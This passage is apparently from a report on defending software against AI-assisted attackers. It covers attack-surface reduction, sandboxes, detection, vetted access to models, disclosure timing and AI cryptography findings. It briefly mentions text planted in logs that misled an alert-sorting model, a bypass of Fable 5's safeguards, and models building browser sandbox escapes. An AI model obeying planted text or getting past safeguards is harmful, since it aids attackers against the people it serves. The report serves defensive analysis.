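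For some code, mathematical proof can provide a stronger guarantee than a safe language. Lbath and colleagues cite a report in which Anthropic used language models to prove that 239 entry points in 123 software libraries can't crash on inputs up to a certain size. These proofs cover every input up to that size, not just the ones somebody tested. But they don't show that a program gives documents only to people authorised to see them, and most failures in verified systems have occurred where they connect to unverified code.

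### Exposing less code

An attacker can't exploit a flaw in code they can't reach. If an office never sends faxes, its administrator can switch off Quillpost's fax module, which puts every flaw in the module out of reach, including those nobody has found. Security specialists call the code that an outsider can reach the "attack surface".

Help Net Security's *Anthropic finds 94 cases where open-source projects drop security controls without warning* (2026) describes a search for needless exposure in 25 open-source projects. Anthropic's Claude found 493 issues. All 11 projects that meant to restrict features to logged-in users had mistakenly left some code reachable before login. Anthropic says the findings in this group weren't immediately exploitable on their own, so the total isn't a count of vulnerabilities.

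The best-documented case is OpenSSH, which people use to log in to computers remotely. Anyone who can connect to an OpenSSH server can send it data before logging in, so flaws in the code that handles this data are especially valuable to attackers. Claude found that outsiders could reach about 4,500 lines of experimental cryptographic code without logging in, even if the administrator had explicitly excluded that cryptographic method. This was possible because the server processed a visitor's key before checking whether it accepted that type of key.

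The first repair, in version 10.5 released in August, was incomplete. It moved the check ahead of the processing, which OpenSSH (2026) noted removed "at least some" of the exposed paths. Claude then found that a visitor could misstate the key type and that certificates could still reach code that should have been behind a check. Version 10.6 addressed both gaps and reduced the OpenSSH code reachable before login by about a fifth.

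Cutting the code by a fifth doesn't necessarily cut the risk by a fifth, because the experimental code may have had more flaws per line than the rest, or none at all. The advantage is that OpenSSH's developers didn't have to know how many flaws it had. TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* quotes Anthropic's argument that reducing the exposure of code lowers the risk from every unknown flaw in it at once, including any that attackers are already using.

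Larger reductions are possible when a system needs only a few features. Lbath and colleagues cite a 2013 study in which leaving out unneeded parts of an operating system kernel reduced its attack surface by 50% to 85%. Like the OpenSSH figure, this measures the reduction in exposed code, not attacks prevented.

Settings can also expose a program unintentionally. Claude found 162 combinations of security-related settings that the projects accepted with no warning or explanation, and 94 of them switched off a protection. A memory-safe language would not have prevented any of these problems. In four projects, administrators could block computers by name, but the block failed if another setting turned off name lookups, because the server then compared the name with a numeric address. In another project, a server that was supposed to require certificates let anyone in when a second option was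 on, and the two options had conflicted for 21 years.

Some code has to stay exposed because people need the features it provides. In November 2026, OpenSSH released a temporary remedy for a critical flaw on Linux systems that handle passwords in a particular way. Root.cz's *OpenSSH 10.6p2 řeší kritickou zranitelnost systémů s musl libc* reports that the cause lay outside OpenSSH's own code. Reducing the attack surface two months earlier would not have helped people who needed password logins. However, the developers advised turning password logins off immediately, which also reduces the attack surface.

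### Sandboxes, separate networks and limited privileges

Containment limits what an attacker gains from a successful exploit. In a browser, for example, an attacker who takes over the process that handles web pages still needs another flaw to get out of the sandbox.

Firefox's sandbox would have stopped the exploits that Opus 4.6 wrote for the browser in early 2026. The model produced only two, at a cost of about $4,000, and Ben Asher and colleagues acknowledge that both worked only because the test environment left out the sandbox and some other defences.

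Within about a month, however, Carlini and colleagues reported that Mythos Preview had combined four flaws into a browser exploit that escaped both the browser's sandbox and the operating system's. One such exploit doesn't show how often the model fails. Mozilla also used AI models to find several ways out of Firefox's sandbox. Its first searches used Opus 4.6, and in these the model could rewrite the code inside the sandboxed process to simulate an attacker who had already taken it over.

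In ExploitGym, turning the software's standard defences back on stopped about 94% of GPT-5.4's exploits but only 71% of Mythos Preview's. GPT-6 Astra later scored 100% on ExploitBench with the defences of Chrome's JavaScript engine on. That benchmark doesn't include the browser's outer sandbox, but defenders can no longer count on a single barrier to stop the best models.

Adding barriers helps less as each becomes easier to cross. If an attacker's model has a 10% chance of crossing each of three barriers, it crosses all three 0.1% of the time. That rises to 12.5% if the chance at each barrier is 50%, and to 73% if it is 90%. These figures assume that the barriers fail independently, but a flaw in the operating system's kernel might open two of them at once.

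A defence that removes a method of attack should hold up better than one that only makes the method harder. In recent years, outside researchers had escaped Firefox's sandbox by altering prototypes, which are shared templates that the browser's more privileged code relied on. Mozilla made these templates unchangeable by default instead of fixing each case. Its engineers later read the logs of their AI searches and saw many attempts to escape this way, which the change had blocked. Mozilla gives no count, but this is a rare observation of an existing defence stopping an AI agent's attempts to get past it.

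Chrome's Site Isolation keeps websites in separate processes so that one site can't read another's data. A 2019 study of this defence, cited by Lbath and colleagues, covers 94 bugs reported between 2014 and 2018 that could have let one site access another's data. New reports of such bugs fell from 9 to 2 in six months. The numbers are small, but they concern real flaws in a widely used browser.

Developers can divide other programs in the same way. JFrog's *Examining OpenSSH Sandboxing and Privilege Separation* explains that OpenSSH has limited the privileges of its pre-login code since 2002, so that an attack at that stage can't take over the administrator account. Version 10.0 went further by moving the login code into a separate program with its own memory.

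An office could apply the same idea to Quillpost by running the print server under an account that can open only the documents in the print queue, and by blocking network connections from the server to the payroll database. An attacker who took over the server through an unknown flaw would then get some documents but not the payroll. Practitioners and government agencies recommend steps like these, but Lbath and colleagues found no study that measured how much harm they prevented. The case for them is still good because they can limit an attacker whichever flaw was used, as long as the office gets the restrictions right and the attacker doesn't find another flaw in whatever enforces them.

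### Detecting what an attacker does after getting in

Jibunoh and colleagues combined three collections of zero-days, with 937 different records dating back to 2006. They conclude that zero-day attacks use a new flaw but usually involve familiar attacker behaviour. With Log4Shell, for example, attackers used an unknown flaw for the very common goal of running their own code on other people's machines.

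Jibunoh and colleagues are sceptical of anomaly detectors, which learn what normal activity looks like and raise an alarm at anything unusual. An attack through an unknown flaw may produce nothing unusual to detect. They give the example of Heartbleed, whose exploitation can look statistically normal. They also criticise studies that test detectors on simulated attacks or altered versions of known ones and call this zero-day detection. They would put more effort into finding flaws before attackers do.

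The same finding can also help defenders. If attackers behave in familiar ways once inside, a defender can look for that behaviour without knowing how they got in. A print server rarely has a good reason to start a command line, read a password file or contact forty other machines within a minute. An alarm for any of these could catch an attacker who used Ana's flaw, Ben's variant or a flaw that nobody has reported.

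The study can't show how well this works, because Jibunoh and colleagues classified flaws but didn't measure how often detectors caught the steps that followed. Their claim about familiar behaviour comes mainly from 42 incidents they collected themselves. Their finding that every zero-day attack involved an unknown flaw is true by definition.

Detection after entry probably works best against flaws that give an attacker control of a machine, since the attacker then has to act on the machine, which gives defenders something to detect. Heartbleed let attackers read secrets from a server's memory, so the theft could be over before any suspicious behaviour began. An employee who uses Quillpost to print someone else's confidential document looks much like an employee printing their own.

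How quickly defenders respond also matters. The AI-assisted campaign that Mandiant investigated in spring 2026 stole thousands of credentials in under six hours, so responding to an alarm the next morning could be too late.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a company records a million events a day, of which 10 are malicious. Its detector catches 90% of the malicious events and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. Each day it raises 9 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in 100 is real. If each alarm takes ten minutes to check, the company needs 21 people working eight-hour days to check them all.

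Catching all 10 malicious events would barely raise the share of alarms that are real, because the false alarms would remain. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall more than a hundredfold, to about 0.0009%.

The company could limit alarms to cases where two different signs of an attack appear together. If the signs were independent and each as accurate as the original detector, it would get about 8 true alarms and 1 false one. But signs often appear together for harmless reasons, such as a software update that starts new programs and contacts new machines. If the second sign also appeared in 5% of the first sign's false alarms, the company would get 50 false alarms for its 8 true ones. That is still far fewer than 1,000, but the company would miss one more malicious event.

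Language models can also help sort alarms. Lbath and colleagues cite a Microsoft report that 80% of its AI system's detections were correct over 120 days of real use. At that rate, the company in the example would have about 2 false alarms for its 9 true ones. But the 80% figure doesn't account for attacks the system missed. In another study, models that sorted alerts missed at least 40.4% of the alerts from an attack in one scenario. Attackers can also influence the logs that the models read, and in a third study, text planted in the logs misled a model.

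### How strong the evidence is for 15 defences

Lbath and colleagues graded the evidence for 15 proposed defences, including some that depend on finding or fixing particular flaws. A strong grade requires a measured improvement in security in large-scale use, confirmed by a second organisation or over several years. A moderate grade requires a measured result on real software. For both grades, the evidence can't come only from a company that sells the defence or the AI model behind it. Everything else gets a weak grade.

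| Defence | Grade | Best evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Memory-safe languages | Strong | Memory errors fell from 76% to below 20% of Android's flaws |
| Smaller attack surface | Moderate | One study removed 50–85% of a kernel's attack surface |
| Searching one's own code | Moderate | Three vendors shipped many times more fixes |
| AI-written patches with human review | Moderate | Maintainers merged about 70% of one programme's patches |
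| Automatic updates of software components | Moderate | Projects accepted 65% of security updates, and 3% broke the build |
| Updates by default | Moderate | Half of vulnerable machines had the patch in 27 days, against 41 with manual updates |
| Compartments within software | Moderate | Site Isolation results |
| Mathematical proof with AI | Weak | One vendor's proofs for 123 libraries |
| Proof required with each bug report | Weak | Two bounty programmes require it, with no measured effect |
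| Automatic checks of patches | Weak | An AI judge matched careful human readings 85% of the time |
| Limited privileges | Weak | Advice only |
| Isolation of systems without updates | Weak | Advice only |
| Several versions of the same program | Weak | AI-written versions gave 43% of the ideal benefit |
| AI-based detection and response | Weak | One vendor reports 80% correct detections |
| Access controls on AI models | Weak | Identity checks exist, with no measured effect on misuse |

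Defenders run several versions of a program because the versions should contain different mistakes, so a flaw in one needn't affect the others. On a benchmark, three versions written by language models gave less than half the benefit expected from independent versions. The duplicate bug reports also suggest that similar models share many blind spots and habits.

A weak grade means that evidence is lacking; the defence may still work. AI-based defences are at a particular disadvantage because they are new. Android's record took six years to build, while most of the AI systems have existed for a year or two, and their results come mainly from vendors and benchmarks. AI-written patches earned a better grade because maintainers outside the company decided whether to accept them. AI-based detection is harder to check independently because nobody has a full list of the attacks it missed.

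None of the grades comes from a test against an attacker using AI, but some of the older evidence should carry over to such attackers better than the rest. Android's results should hold however good attackers' models become, because a model can't find a memory error that isn't there. It is less certain that the results for Site Isolation and other compartments will hold, because these defences rely partly on further flaws being hard to find and exploit. A useful test would run the same agent against two copies of a simulated office network, one with separated systems and limited privileges and one without, and compare how far it got. The UK's AI Security Institute already tests models on simulated network attacks, so this should be feasible.

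## Limiting access to models, findings and technical details

A defender who can't repair or contain a flaw in time may still be able to slow attackers. AI companies can restrict access to their most capable models, people who find flaws can keep them private, and maintainers can publish fixes with few technical details. All three restrictions also hinder honest users, so their value depends on how long they delay attackers and whom they burden.

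### A head start for selected defenders

Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected organisations when it launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. It expected similar abilities to spread soon, possibly to people who would not use them safely, and wanted the owners of important software to search their code for flaws first. The outside launch partners were the Linux Foundation and ten large companies, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations got access.

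This head start lasted about four months, at least for browser attacks, until the open-weight GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview. The median time from report to fix in coordinated disclosures is also about four months, so the benefit depended heavily on how quickly each software owner could fix flaws. Mozilla could fix hundreds within weeks, but most open-source projects could not.

One objection is that a private company decided who got the head start. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access, and that by early June it had given access to more than 200 companies and governments. OpenAI's Fouad Matin told reporters in April that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity. But OpenAI also limited its more permissive model at first to vetted security vendors, organisations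 and researchers, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026).

Favouring large firms is easier to justify when they make the software that needs repair. A fix in Windows protects hundreds of millions of people who never had access to the model. The case is weaker for partners that mainly sell security products, since early access also gives them an advantage over smaller competitors.

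Both companies have since widened access. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, Anthropic offers $35 million in model credits to organisations that help open-source maintainers, partly for patching.

### Safeguards and vetted users

Suppose Ana asks a model to find missing length checks in Quillpost, and a criminal sends the same request. The model cannot reliably tell them apart. Its developer can block both, help both or try to find out who is asking.

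Anthropic blocks many such requests in its general models. On 9 June it released Fable 5, which has the same underlying model as Mythos 5 but much stronger safeguards. Smaller AI systems called classifiers check each exchange and send blocked requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless, so that a classifier mistake is less likely to let a harmful one through. OpenAI also warned that its safeguards might affect legitimate work by developers and security professionals.

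People who need more can apply for vetted access. Since October 2026, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers.

| Tier | Main work allowed | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised attack tests and exploit development | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Two weeks, currently longer |
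| Specialized Access | Authorised attack tests on critical infrastructure | Organisations, for up to 25 users | None, since the US government takes part in each review |

Ana could get Defense Access by proving her identity. If she works alone, though, she can't get the tier that covers exploit development, however good her record is. A small testing firm without a recognised credential has to be at least a year old, employ two certified testers and provide evidence of recent work. The classifiers may block permitted tasks even for approved users.

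OpenAI's programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, works in a similar way. Individuals can verify their identity online and companies can apply through a representative, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. OpenAI says that approved defenders get fewer refusals when they look for vulnerabilities, analyse compiled programs or test patches, but that the safeguards still block attacks on other people's systems. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that when OpenAI announced the wider release of Astra in September, it again limited the strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers at first.

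Stolen accounts are a weakness of any vetting system, since underground shops already resell access to AI models. Both companies therefore require stronger login protection for their most permissive access. Nobody has published a measurement of how much vetting reduces misuse.

If vetting shuts both an attacker and Ana out of the best models, both can switch to open-weight ones, which are a few months behind, while approved defenders keep the full advantage. That seems reasonable when approved defenders can fix the software Ana cares about, but it serves small projects poorly, because somebody like Ana may be the only person looking for flaws in them.

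### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, three days after the two models were released, the US government barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from accessing them. The company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls on advanced AI.

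The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several vulnerabilities and, in one case, written code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic later gave weaker models the same tasks. It says several of them, including GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models it tried could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. If the result is correct, the government's action denied attackers almost nothing that they couldn't get from another model.

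The government had a broader concern, that hostile users could get around the safeguards that prevent misuse, as Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. In the first few days, officials may not have known how much the method could do, and a suspension is much easier to reverse than a successful attack. But these reasons justify only a short suspension.

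Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objects that if one narrow bypass were enough to recall a model, no company could release a new one, because no developer can yet prevent every bypass. Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but says it should do so through a transparent process set out in law.

In late June the government let more than 100 US companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Foreign partners in Glasswing were still waiting for Mythos 5 then, so the order restricted them longest. Fable 5 came back with a new classifier that blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases but interrupts harmless coding more often.

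Other government restrictions are harder to assess because they are secret. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency (NSA) examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. Outsiders don't know which models were delayed or why, so they can't judge what the delays achieved.

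### How long to keep a finding private

The finder of a flaw usually publishes it 90 days after reporting it to the maintainer, even if it hasn't been fixed. In April, Anthropic allowed itself up to 45 more days before publishing its full reports, for a maximum of 135. A longer wait gives the maintainer more time to fix the flaw but also gives other people more time to find it.

A simple model shows the size of this trade-off. Suppose a company reports 1,000 flaws, and maintainers fix half of the unfixed ones every 100 days, which is close to the median in past disclosures. The yearly rediscovery rate is 50%, the planning assumption used earlier. The company publishes any flaws still unfixed at the deadline.

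| Deadline | Flaws that somebody else finds before a fix | Flaws published without a fix |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 days | 50 | 812 |
| 90 days | 118 | 536 |
| 135 days | 150 | 392 |

Moving the deadline from 90 to 135 days leads to 32 more rediscoveries, but 144 fewer flaws become public without a fix. If the yearly rediscovery rate were 90%, there would be 65 more rediscoveries instead of 32, and the longer deadline would still look better. Rediscovery is also usually less harmful than publication, because the second finder may be another researcher who reports the flaw.

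The model leaves out the main purpose of a deadline, which is to make maintainers work faster. A large company that expects publication on day 90 can move engineers onto the repair, but curl's six volunteers can't do much more than they already do. This is a good reason to hold well-staffed companies to 90 days or less and to give extra time to volunteers who are working on a fix.

Even a 90-day disclosure deadline is too long for flaws that almost any model can find, so Linux kernel maintainers treat AI-found bugs as already public. Finders also shorten the deadline when attackers are already using a flaw. Google's Project Zero normally allows seven days in such cases.

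Project Zero has also tried publishing a small part of each finding early. Since July 2025, it has announced the affected product and the deadline within about a week of each report. Companies that build on that product then know to expect a fix. The product name also gives attackers a hint about where to look, which is weak for something as large as Windows but would be much stronger for Quillpost.

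### What governments keep and what companies must report

Governments withhold findings too. In the US, agencies meet under the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose software flaws that the government has found or bought. They weigh a flaw's value for intelligence and law enforcement against the danger to people who use the software, and consider how likely somebody else is to find it. Under the charter that the White House published in 2017, disclosure is the default, and the agencies are supposed to reconsider each withheld flaw every year.

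A yearly review made more sense when rediscovery was rare. At RAND's median rate of 5.7%, about one secret flaw in 18 would become public between reviews, compared with half at a rate of 50%. AI searches therefore weaken the case for keeping flaws in popular open-source software secret, and they make a yearly review far too slow for those that agencies still withhold. The public can't tell whether practice has changed, because the government discloses little about individual decisions.

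The US government is also starting to collect findings from AI companies. An executive order of 2 June set up a vulnerability clearinghouse shared between agencies, and Anthropic has agreed to take part. It could remove duplicates and send reports to the right maintainers. But it would also hold details of many unfixed flaws, which would make it an attractive target for attackers.

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act raises the same concern. Since 11 September 2026, it has required manufacturers to report any vulnerability in their products that attackers are exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about the attacks, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a remedy becoming available. The reports go to a national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA.

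While the EU was drafting the law, security experts argued that the 24-hour rule would give governments a list of unfixed flaws that spies could steal or misuse. The final version lets a national team delay forwarding a report when there are good security reasons. The reporting duty covers only exploited flaws, so it leaves out most of what AI searches find. A volunteer who gives Quillpost away would generally be exempt, but a company that sells printers containing it would have to report attacks on those printers.

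These reports can help other defenders learn about an attack sooner, provided the authorities pass the information on quickly. They don't deprive attackers of anything, since somebody is already using the flaw.

### Publishing less about a fix

Maintainers can also withhold details when they release a fix. In Pu and colleagues' Linux experiment, removing the commit messages reduced an agent's successes by about 30%, which is useful but leaves most of the risk.

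The same experiment suggests that withholding a report for Anthropic's extra 45 days delays attackers by hours at most if an agent can trigger the flaw from the fix alone. But the agent never triggered 36 of the 100 Linux flaws, often because it misunderstood the mistake in the code. A detailed report would have explained the mistake, so for flaws like these the delay could give users useful extra time to install the patch.

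Defenders need many of the same technical details that attackers would use. One fix for a serious Linux flaw never reached Fedora 7 because nobody had recognised its importance. Vague commit messages make such oversights more likely, while skilled attackers have a strong incentive to read every change regardless.

Detailed records also help defenders find new flaws. Wu, Eykholt and colleagues could identify the fix for only about one in seven of their severe CVEs, and clearer links between CVE entries and their fixes would presumably have given them more rules for finding variants. Attackers could write the same rules, though they have less use for a flaw they can't exploit.

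Maintainers don't have to publish every detail of a flaw at once. Users need to know immediately that a change fixes a security problem, which versions the problem affects and whether a temporary workaround exists, but most don't need an input that triggers the flaw. For Quillpost, the maintainer could release the new line and a plain warning on the first day, then add Ana's crashing document to the public tests a month later.

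Even this hinders some defenders. A printer company that has adapted the fix to its own version of Quillpost would want Ana's document to check that the repair works. The maintainer could send the document privately to companies she knows use Quillpost, but open-source projects often don't know who uses their code.

A research paper that describes a new kind of software mistake helps both maintainers and attackers look for it. Once maintainers understand the mistake, a ready-made exploit helps them much less, although other researchers may need it to confirm the result. Delaying only the exploit therefore seems better than leaving out the method, unless no repair is available yet.

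### The cryptography findings of 2026

Cryptography protects data using mathematical problems that are very hard to solve. In 2026, AI models found weaknesses in several of these problems, and the companies disclosed much more about some than others.

| | July | November | December |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the models found | A strong attack on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and a better attack on a weakened version of the AES cipher | A theoretical quantum attack on some lattice problems, which underlie new encryption standards | Weaknesses in the mathematics behind some cryptography now in use |
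| Who found it | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic and OpenAI, separately |
| What they disclosed | The methods | The methods, after private review | That the weaknesses exist |

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) could describe the July findings openly because they didn't affect any system in use. Publication also let others check them. The HAWK attack runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that anyone with the code can therefore see whether it recovers the keys. The AES result is harder to verify, because experts must confirm that even a computer-checked proof proves the right statement.

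The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thinks there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at breaking cryptography. The world is already moving to post-quantum algorithms, which are meant to withstand quantum computers, so any weak candidates among them can still be replaced.

In November, Anthropic first shared its lattice findings with a few cryptographers. *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (Knodel, 2026) describes how rumours of a devastating breakthrough spread before publication. *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (Zvi Mowshowitz, thezvi) adds that someone who said he had been briefed posted a hash of the paper's title, and that the title was public by the next morning. A hash hides a long report well, but people can guess a short title and check each guess by computing its hash.

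When Anthropic published the papers that evening, a group of cryptographers had already assessed that the attack would need more computation than those already known against the current standards. Private review had given them time to check the result, even though it hadn't kept the result secret.

Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed far less in December. They said in a joint statement that the weaknesses had always existed in the underlying mathematics, did not affect the US post-quantum standards and posed no immediate threat to the public (Anthropic, 2026). The companies had reported the weaknesses to the government and restricted access to the findings, and would not publish their methods or exact discovery dates. They are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

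The companies haven't explained how their unreleased models found the weaknesses, so the case isn't evidence that a model can infer such attacks from published papers.

Withholding the methods harms defenders less here than it would for most software flaws, because they already know the remedy. A hospital can move to post-quantum cryptography without understanding the attack. Without the details, though, it is harder to decide which systems to move first, and independent cryptographers can't check the assurance that there is no immediate threat. Google and Mozilla announced on 3 December that they were moving away from P-256, a common cryptographic standard. Such announcements help others set priorities but may also hint at where the weaknesses are.

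The New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency asked Anthropic and OpenAI to suspend their cryptography research, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). The companies announced no pause and appeared to confirm that their tests were continuing. VandeHei says it is unclear whether every company complied, and reports that intelligence officials feared China might steal the work.

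Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer who co-founded a company that sells encryption products, supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). She argues that cryptography became strong through decades of open attempts to break it, and that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

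Her argument about independent discovery is persuasive. Two companies found weaknesses separately within months, so a third group could plausibly do the same, and a pause by American companies would leave defenders without a warning. The research also had a concrete benefit, as VandeHei reports that the companies' disclosures led the NSA to issue its public warning sooner than even they had expected.

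Theft is a better reason for caution, because an attacker who steals a finished method doesn't need to be able to discover it. But the first response to that risk should be to tighten security around the results and the models, which the companies say they have done. A pause would prevent the theft of results that don't exist yet, but it wouldn't protect existing ones.

Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. If open-weight models catch up in mathematics as quickly as they have in cyber tasks, other people could find similar weaknesses at about the same time. Many hospitals, public agencies and makers of long-lived devices will need longer to move. Moving later also can't protect messages that attackers have already recorded in the hope of decrypting them.
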